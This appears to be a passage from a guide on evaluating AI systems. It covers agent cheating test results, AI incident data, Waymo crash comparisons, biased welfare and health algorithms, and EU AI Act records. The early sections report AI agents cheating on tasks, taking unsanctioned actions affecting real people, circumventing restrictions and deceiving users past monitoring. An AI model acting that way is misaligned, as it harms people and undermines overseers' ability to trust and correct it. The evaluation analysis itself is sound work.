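Gray Swan has tested 20 models. These are some of the results, including three from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
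| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Every model in the table is tested on the same scenarios, so readers can compare models in a way that providers' own reports rarely allow. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train their models to pass. A gap as large as the one between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is a good reason to prefer one model to another for unsupervised work.

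How often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats on real tasks also depends on how many of them offer an opportunity, so the test rate is not the share of real tasks on which it will cheat. Suppose a company's agent completes 10,000 tasks a day and, as in the test, cheats on 8.0 per cent of those that offer a similar shortcut. It would cheat 16 times a day if 200 tasks offered such a shortcut, and 400 times if 5,000 did. The company can find out which figure is closer only by checking its own logs.

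The average can also hide which scenarios a model cheats in. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have good reason to avoid the first model, but the low overall score would not reveal this.

Test conditions can differ from real use in other ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for a test it published in December, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

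In an earlier test, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs, the 95% interval is about 11 to 35 per cent. The result shows that the model can take such actions, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so for ordinary customers, who get different tasks and a version with safeguards.

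Test and monitoring figures for the same model can differ by a factor of thousands. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists destructive behaviour in 18 to 25 per cent of coding tests in which testers supplied a prewritten beginning. In monitoring, Anthropic found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs). The two figures cover different behaviour and have different denominators. If a task took 300 completions and each had a 0.01 per cent chance of a violation, about 3 per cent of tasks would contain one.

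Test results can still be an early warning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that minor cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA cites some supporting evidence from research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But that research concerned what models learn in training, so it does not show how much more harm to expect from a model that scores 8 per cent than from one that scores 4 per cent.

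### Who can see the evidence

Providers hold most of the logs from real use, and InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own evaluations. Providers decide which behaviour to look for, how to define it and whether to publish the result. They also have a good reason not to release everything, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing names is often not enough to make these conversations anonymous. Anthropic's values study dealt with this by publishing aggregated results, but outsiders cannot read the conversations to check whether they would have labelled them the same way.

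A company that uses an agent can usually keep its own logs and check them as Zhang did. Researchers without such logs need people to share their conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish the conversations, and collected a million. People who accept such an offer may use a chatbot differently from those who pay for a private account, and are probably less likely to confide in it.

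Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents with AI agents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports and rated 121 of them, or 3.4 per cent, as severe. The incidents are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without incident, so the collection cannot show how often such incidents occur. It is more useful for identifying behaviours to look for. The most common label, overeagerness, applied to 43 per cent of the reports, while reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan tests for, applied to only 6 per cent.

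Outsiders can also send a system their own prompts, much as paired testing uses fictitious applicants. This method covers only the situations testers think to try, and few would have thought to check whether a model browsing random web pages would volunteer as a witness to a murder.

A provider can give selected outsiders access under an agreement, as Anthropic did with METR. This helped even before METR had read anything, because Anthropic found transcripts it had previously missed while it was preparing the material.

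*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that scores known cases for overreach and deception, includes 25 cases in which the agent did both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the catalogue can include only incidents that left enough evidence for someone to find, so it would omit any agent that had successfully erased the evidence.

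## Impact evidence and the problem of attribution

Impact evidence concerns a system's effects on people and the environment. It includes injuries, lost benefits, complaints, successful appeals, changes in behaviour and energy use. To interpret a raw count of any of these, an evaluator also needs a denominator (the number of times the effect could have occurred) and a comparison with what happens without the system.

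| Measure | Divide by | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Miles driven or patients treated | The same activity under human control in similar conditions |
| Lost benefits | Eligible people whose claims the system handled | Wrongful losses under the previous procedure |
| Complaints | People affected who knew they could complain | Complaints about the previous procedure |
| Successful appeals | Appeals decided and, separately, all adverse decisions | Appeals against decisions made without the system |
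| Changes in behaviour | People who use the system | Similar people who do not, over the same period |
| Energy use | Tasks completed | The energy needed to do the same tasks another way |

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) mentions that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and that the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding its childcare benefits system. These counts are enough to show that both cases were disasters, but working out which procedure made more mistakes per claim would also require the number of claims each one handled.

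Successful appeals need to be counted as a share of all appeals and as a share of all refusals. Suppose a welfare office refuses 1,000 applications, 40 people appeal and 24 of them win. Sixty per cent of the appeals succeed, but the office has reversed only 2.4 per cent of its refusals. The true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere between these figures, or higher, because people with good cases may lack the time or confidence to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of the other 960 refusals would give a better estimate than waiting for more appeals.

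### What would have happened anyway

Even a correct rate does not show that the system caused the effect. If an employer hires fewer women after introducing the CV tool, the tool may be the cause, but the employer may also have had fewer vacancies. The attribution problem is that nobody can observe the same employer in the same months without the tool, so evaluators have to use other data to estimate what would have happened.

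The most reliable way to measure a hiring tool's effect is a randomised rollout. An employer with 40 branches could draw lots to decide which 20 get the tool now and which 20 get it in six months. The two groups of branches should then differ little in other respects, so a large gap between them is probably due to the tool. However, applicants at one branch share the same managers and vacancies, so 20,000 applicants at 40 branches provide less information than 20,000 unconnected people. Women whom the tool rejects at one branch may also apply at another, which would make the tool's effect harder to detect.

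If the employer has already chosen the branches, an evaluator can compare changes over time in branches with and without the tool. Suppose these shares of women applicants got jobs:

| | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches with the tool | 4.0% | 3.0% | −1.0 |
| Branches without it | 3.8% | 3.2% | −0.6 |
| Estimated effect of the tool | | | −0.4 |

An evaluator who compared only the figures before and after would attribute the whole 1.0-point drop to the tool. The control group suggests that 0.6 points of the drop would have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if both sets of branches would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which the evaluator can partly check by seeing whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier months.

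Without earlier data, the evaluator can match each branch that has the tool with a similar one that does not, for example in size, location and number of vacancies. Matching can account only for recorded differences. If recruiters were already overworked at the branches that asked for the tool, the evaluator may attribute the effects of overwork to the software.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a comparison of the matched kind. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself and reports these rates per million miles:

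| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark implies about 1,023 crashes with injuries over that distance. Waymo had about 182, including crashes that were not its cars' fault.

The benchmark starts with police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only crashes involving passenger vehicles on the types of road its service uses, leaving out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove on those roads. It then raises the human injury crash rate, because human drivers do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

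Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes. The US as a whole had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes, because most crashes involve more than one. A Waymo car that hits another car adds one vehicle to Waymo's count, so the national vehicle rate is the right kind of comparison. Using the crash rate instead would exaggerate Waymo's relative risk by about three quarters.

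Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison, which has no such adjustment, shows a difference of 82 per cent. It also helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty and so have fewer people to injure, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

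The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark implies. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also records the severity as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time, so the count could rise.

The analysis leaves out several things:

- Freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles.
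- A separate rate for deaths, because the mileage is still too low to give a reliable one.
- Crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits someone else. Police data would not count the Waymo car as a vehicle in such a crash.
- The time of day. People crash more often late at night, but the data on human mileage are annual averages.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes the danger on today's roads. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver would need a different benchmark, and Waymo says there are no public data from which to calculate one for taxis.

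An outside study supports the main finding. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. They also had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police, though the difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo.

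Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox, although it found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles. Trends in raw counts are also unreliable because the federal reporting rule changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Before then, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

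A service with a low crash rate per mile can still increase total injuries, since some passengers might otherwise have walked or taken a train. The result depends on how much human driving the service replaces, so Waymo is wrong to argue that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net rise in crashes. At the published injury rates, 100 Waymo miles have to replace about 18 miles of average human driving to keep total injuries from rising. That seems likely for a taxi service, but crash data cannot confirm it. Researchers would have to ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, or compare traffic in similar districts with and without the service.

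### When the outcome is the wrong one

A good comparison can still mislead if it uses a poor measure of the outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

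The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

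The scores were well calibrated for spending but not for illness, so an evaluator who checked them against costs would have found little wrong. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

To estimate the effect on access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm would probably change the share less. When the team trained its own versions, the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 per cent if it predicted active chronic conditions.

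Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but this corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score band.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The team therefore examined test results, including blood pressure and blood sugar, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

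The study shows who missed out on extra care, but not how much their health suffered. An evaluator could estimate the harm by comparing the later health of patients just above and just below the 97th percentile. The two groups should be about equally ill at the start, so a later difference in their health would probably come from the programme.

Finding a bad proxy does not always require millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method called AEquity on the same problem with 1,024 patients. The method compares outcomes already in the data, so it works only if the data include a better measure than cost.

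### Amsterdam's live test

Smart Check, the Amsterdam welfare tool whose biases reappeared in live use, could harm applicants. Investigators could summon the people it selected, visit their homes or demand their bank records, and benefit payments could arrive late.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's wrong flags with three different denominators:

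| Wrong flags as a share of | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Applicants the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the third shows that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city changed the weights of cases in the training data, this gap nearly disappeared.

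In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer investigations, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the project in November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

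Part of the failure arose because more than half of the cases in the training data needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city set the threshold for a flag too low and could easily have raised it, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.9 to 1.6, so the pilot might have been too small to show that the model treated women worse. The city stopped without such proof because, its project manager Paul de Koning said, it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. That is a reasonable standard when mistakes affect people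 who need welfare.

It is also unclear whether women were worse off than they would have been without the model. Before the pilot, the city had, unusually, tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so no live comparison was possible, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register describes an employee checking each flag, which would reveal wrong flags but not whom caseworkers would have picked on their own.

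A randomised pilot could have shown whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers. The city could have sent half the applications to each, then had investigators check the flagged cases without knowing who had chosen them. The investigators would also have had to check some unflagged applications from each half to find the cases each method missed. Instead, the city went back to a procedure that its own analysis had found biased, without evidence from live use on whether that procedure was fairer than the model.

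Lighthouse Reports found that wrong flags were more likely for applicants with children, a group the city's bias analysis did not cover.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate of harm

Where nobody has run a study, people often turn to incident databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the media, and numbers each incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new incidents from February to April 2026, and a later roundup (Atherton, 2026) adds 148 from May to July, bringing the numbering to 1,618. In November 2026, the OECD's larger monitor, which draws on news articles, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm).

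The AI Incident Database thus added 36 per cent more incidents in the second quarter than in the first. This does not mean AI did 36 per cent more harm, because many of the events happened earlier and editors found some by searching places they had previously neglected. For example, Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans, and the later batch includes a cluster of incidents from Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that counts for past years keep changing as editors add old cases.

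Incident databases miss harms that nobody notices or reports. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police became public only because Anthropic found it in its own records. The databases also count each event as one incident regardless of scale, so a scandal affecting 35,000 families can count the same as one fake video. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity. Sorting makes the entries easier to compare, but it doesn't add the incidents that never reached the database.

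Like the agent incidents that users reported online, the databases also don't show how often AI is used. If the number of incidents doubles while the use of AI triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, provided that people report the same share of incidents. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news depends on what journalists write about. A burst of articles about AI companies' shares would lower the percentage without making anyone safer. An employer about to buy a CV tool could still use the databases to look up past failures and check whether its own records would reveal similar ones.

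### Late and thinly spread effects

Some harms take longer to appear than most evaluations last. The wrongful accusations in the Dutch childcare scandal continued for six years, put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. A three-month pilot could have counted wrong accusations, but not most of the debts that followed. Recruiters who rely on the CV tool may become worse at judging applications themselves, and the employer might not notice until the tool fails.

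If every branch of a company has used a hiring tool for five years, it may be impossible to tell how recruiters would have done without it. To make that comparison, the employer would need to measure recruiters' performance before introducing the tool and keep a few randomly chosen branches without it for longer. If the tool turns out to be fairer than the recruiters, applicants at those branches would have to wait for the improvement.

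Other effects are too small for any one organisation to detect from its own data. Suppose a tool that many employers use lowers women's chance of getting a job from 3.0 to 2.9 per cent per application. Over 10 million applications from women, they would get 10,000 fewer jobs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 450,000 applications from women with the tool and as many without it. An employer with 400 women applicants a month would take more than 90 years to collect either sample. The vendor could collect both much sooner by pooling data from all its clients, but only if they told it whom they had hired.

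## What governance records show, and who holds them

The CV tool's vendor and the employer using it both keep governance records, which an evaluator can often read in days, whereas a study of the tool's impact could take years. But each organisation holds only some of the records, and writes most of them about itself. The vendor knows what data it trained the software on, for example, but it doesn't know whom its clients hired, and the employer doesn't know how the vendor chose the data.

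### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model documentation | Where the training data came from and which tests the maker ran | Whether the results hold for this employer's applicants | Model maker, vendor |
| Risk register | That someone foresaw a risk by a certain date and made a person responsible for it | Risks nobody thought of, and whether the remedy worked | Vendor, employer |
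| Impact assessment | Whom the organisation expected to affect, and how | What happened to those people | Employer |
| Event log | What the tool received and put out, and when | Whether the output was right or fair | Whoever runs the software |
| Human-override log | Which decisions people reversed | How many decisions they examined and left alone | Employer |
| Complaint file | That someone objected, and what reply they got | People who did not know they could complain | Employer, sometimes vendor |
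| Incident report | What an organisation says it knew about a failure, and when it told the authorities | Failures nobody noticed | Vendor, authorities |
| Change history | Which version ran on a given day | Whether a change affected the tool's decisions | Vendor |

A record is most convincing when it counts against the organisation that wrote it. Suppose the vendor notes in its March risk register that career breaks may lower women's scores, and gives a manager until June to deal with this. If the entry is unchanged in September, the vendor knew about the risk and missed its own deadline. Measuring the tool's outputs could not prove this. An entry marked "resolved" is weaker evidence, because the vendor has a reason to write that whether or not it has fixed the problem. Vendors also have a reason to leave out awkward risks, so a short register may mean either that the tool has few risks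 or that the vendor left some out to protect itself legally.

An empty complaint file is just as ambiguous. In the VDE catalogue, Hauschke and Hildebrandt give the top grade for access to feedback channels if everyone with a justified interest can use them and gets a direct reply. If only users can, the grade is a B. The CV tool's users are recruiters, so an employer with a B could have no complaints on file because applicants have no way to submit them.

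The file's contents also depend on what counts as a complaint. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft standard from the European standards bodies, defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks regulatory requirements or has caused or is causing harm. An applicant's question about why the tool rejected her would not meet this definition, though ten such questions in a week from women with career breaks would be worth investigating.

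Evaluators can learn things by linking records that they couldn't learn from any single record. Suppose the selection rate for women falls from 21 to 17 per cent in March. The vendor's change history lists an update on 10 March, and the employer's records show that it raised the cut-off score on 12 March. To separate the two effects, the vendor could run February's CVs through the new version and apply the old cut-off. This works only if someone has kept those CVs and the event log contains their original scores. If the log also gives the version number for each score, the evaluator can check whether the update reached this employer on 10 March.

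### Three questions about the override log

An evaluator should ask whether a record exists, whether the measure it describes is adequate, and whether that measure worked in practice. The CEN-CENELEC draft has terms for similar distinctions. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that something fulfils specified requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Effectiveness is the extent to which an organisation carried out its plans and got the results it planned.

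*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticises companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

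The employer's override log, which lists the rejections that recruiters reversed, shows how far apart the three answers can be.

The employer may say that recruiters can reverse any rejection, but it may have no record of them doing so. Under the VDE catalogue's indicator on protecting an operator's decision-making, only an A requires a record of both the system's proposal and the human's decision. A system can get a B if its interface lets the operator influence decisions and the employer documents how much control people have. If the employer logs reversals, the evaluator can compare the log with the interview calendar. For example, if 22 rejected applicants had interviews but the log lists 15 reversals, seven are missing from the log.

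**Is the measure adequate?** Suppose the log is complete and recruiters reversed 15 of the tool's 1,490 rejections that month. What this means depends on which files they read:

| Rejected files that recruiters read | What 15 reversals suggest |
|---|---|
| All 1,490 | The tool wrongly rejected about 1% of these applicants, and recruiters corrected the mistakes |
| 149 chosen at random | About 10% of rejections were wrong, so the unread files contain about 135 more mistakes |
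| 20 from applicants who complained | Most of these complaints were justified, but the other 1,470 files could contain few mistakes or many |

In the second case, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 16 per cent, or roughly 80 to 215 uncorrected mistakes. The random sample measures the problem well but corrects few of the mistakes, since nine in ten rejected applicants get no review. An employer that wanted to correct more of them could use the sample to find which kinds of CV the tool misjudges, and then have recruiters read every CV of those kinds.

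The estimate from the random sample is accurate only if recruiters recognised every suitable applicant they read about. A second recruiter could test this by rereading the 134 files that the first one left as rejections, without seeing the tool's score. If she passes 12 of them, the first recruiter caught only 15 of 27 wrong rejections, or 56 per cent, and the estimated share of wrong rejections rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The second recruiter can be wrong too, so the employer should have someone look closely at the 12 files on which they disagree.

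Timestamps are a cheaper check. If the first recruiter got through 149 files in 20 minutes, she spent about eight seconds on each.

Even careful reviews can make the outcome less fair. Suppose 11 of the 15 reversals favoured men and four favoured women. The selection rate would rise from 30 to 31.1 per cent for men and from 21 to 21.4 per cent for women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.69. The employer could truthfully report that people oversee the tool and correct its mistakes, even though their corrections slightly widened the gap.

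### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act will require organisations to create several of these records, but later than planned. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time.

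| Duty | Who has it | Start date for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging and keep the logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversee and monitor the system and keep its logs (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Some deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor the system after release (Article 72) | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026 |
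| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the last two duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the date for incident reports. But both duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the duties probably have no practical effect on the CV tool before then. An evaluator who asks for these records today may find that nobody was required to create them.

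Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The Act does not explicitly require a log of overrides, so the vendor of a CV-screening tool could log every score without giving recruiters anywhere to record that they reversed one.

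Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. In the copy of *Article 26* published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the system runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may hold no logs. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes a matching duty for providers to keep the logs they control, so the logs should exist somewhere.

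A six-month retention period can be too short for an evaluator to compare one year with the next. An employer that recruits graduates every autumn, for example, could delete one year's log before the next year's applications arrive. Keeping applicants' data for longer increases the risk to their privacy, but monthly totals by sex and tool version take up little space and identify hardly anyone.

**Deployers' other duties.** An employer must follow the vendor's instructions, manage the data it feeds into the tool, monitor how the tool works and assign competent people to oversee it. It must also tell applicants that it uses AI in decisions about them, and notify workers' representatives and affected workers if it uses a high-risk system at work. Telling applicants should also make the complaint file more informative.

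Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that screened applicants with the CV tool would have to do one, but a supermarket chain would not. Before first use, the city would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

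The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data-protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a template questionnaire. This saves work, but a form makes it easy to write predictions that can't be tested, such as "low risk of gender bias." If a city instead predicted an impact ratio above 0.90, an evaluator could check the prediction against the decision log a year later.

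**Monitoring after release.** The vendor must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life. The original Act would have given all providers a binding template for this plan. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt their plans to their products but makes the plans harder for outsiders to compare. The vendor's main difficulty, with or without a template, is that it needs its clients to report what happened to applicants.

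**Serious incidents.** The Act counts an event as a serious incident if it leads to one of these outcomes:

- A person's death or serious harm to a person's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and less for deaths and some other cases. A deployer that identifies an incident must first tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, as VDE explains. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents a draft form for these reports.

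Unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could fall under the third outcome, but it causes no visible malfunction. Someone has to calculate the selection rates, rule out a lawful reason for the gap and conclude that the tool's use was unlawful. Until then, nobody is aware of an incident and the reporting deadline does not begin, so a vendor that never checks the rates may never have to report anything.

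The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it must usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

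**Access for equality bodies.** Applicants cannot demand the vendor's technical files, but an equality body (a public body that enforces the right to non-discrimination) can get them through the market surveillance authority, the regulator for products on sale. Under the amended Article 77, the authority must share documents the equality body needs for its work, and obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The equality body has to know what to ask for, which again depends on someone having noticed a problem.

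### Tools already on sale

Many hiring tools may be exempt from these duties for years. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market before the start date has to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the system's type and model, so it also applies to new copies. If the vendor first sold the CV tool in the EU in 2026 and makes no significant change to its design, it could still sell the tool to new clients in 2030 without building in the required logs. The exemption also covers deployers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Data-protection and discrimination law apply in any case.

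Whether the other records are required may therefore depend on the change history. A vendor has good reason to describe each update as minor, and it may be hard to say whether retraining the tool on 50,000 new CVs changes its design. An evaluator should ask for test results from before and after each update as well as the vendor's description. If one in five applicants would get a different decision after an update, the update is not minor, even if lawyers conclude that the design hasn't changed.

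### Management-system standards

A company can also have its record-keeping certified by an outside body under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

EN 18286 is its European counterpart, written specifically for the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), this standard on quality management for AI providers came out in October 2026, the first of those the Commission had requested for high-risk systems. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the other standards were still in development when the briefing was updated.

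A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, which is a separate step from publication. EN 18286 mainly covers quality management requirements, so a provider that followed it fully would not be presumed to have an accurate tool or unbiased data.

According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the European standards body's description of EN 18286, companies can combine that standard with ISO/IEC 42001. The two standards differ in purpose. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality standards also cover what customers expect. The draft has chapters on suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after release and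 incident reports. It also suggests optional ways to check whether a company has controlled risks to fundamental rights, such as consulting the people affected or their representatives, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts.

EN 18286 is for providers, so it does not cover the employer's override log. ISO/IEC 42001 can cover the employer, but a certificate mainly shows that an organisation has a system for managing its AI and that an outsider checked it. This is useful evidence that records exist and that someone has considered whether the measures are adequate, but weak evidence that recruiters find the tool's mistakes.

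### Evidence along the supply chain

If the vendor rebuilds the CV tool around another company's language model, three organisations then hold evidence about the tool. The vendor is the integrator, the company that turns the model into a product, and the Act treats it as the provider of the CV tool.

| Organisation | What it usually knows | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Sources of the general training data, test results for the model, dates of model updates | How the tool uses the model, who applies for the jobs |
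| Vendor | Instructions to the model, hiring data used for training, test results for the tool | What is in the model's training data, whom clients hire |
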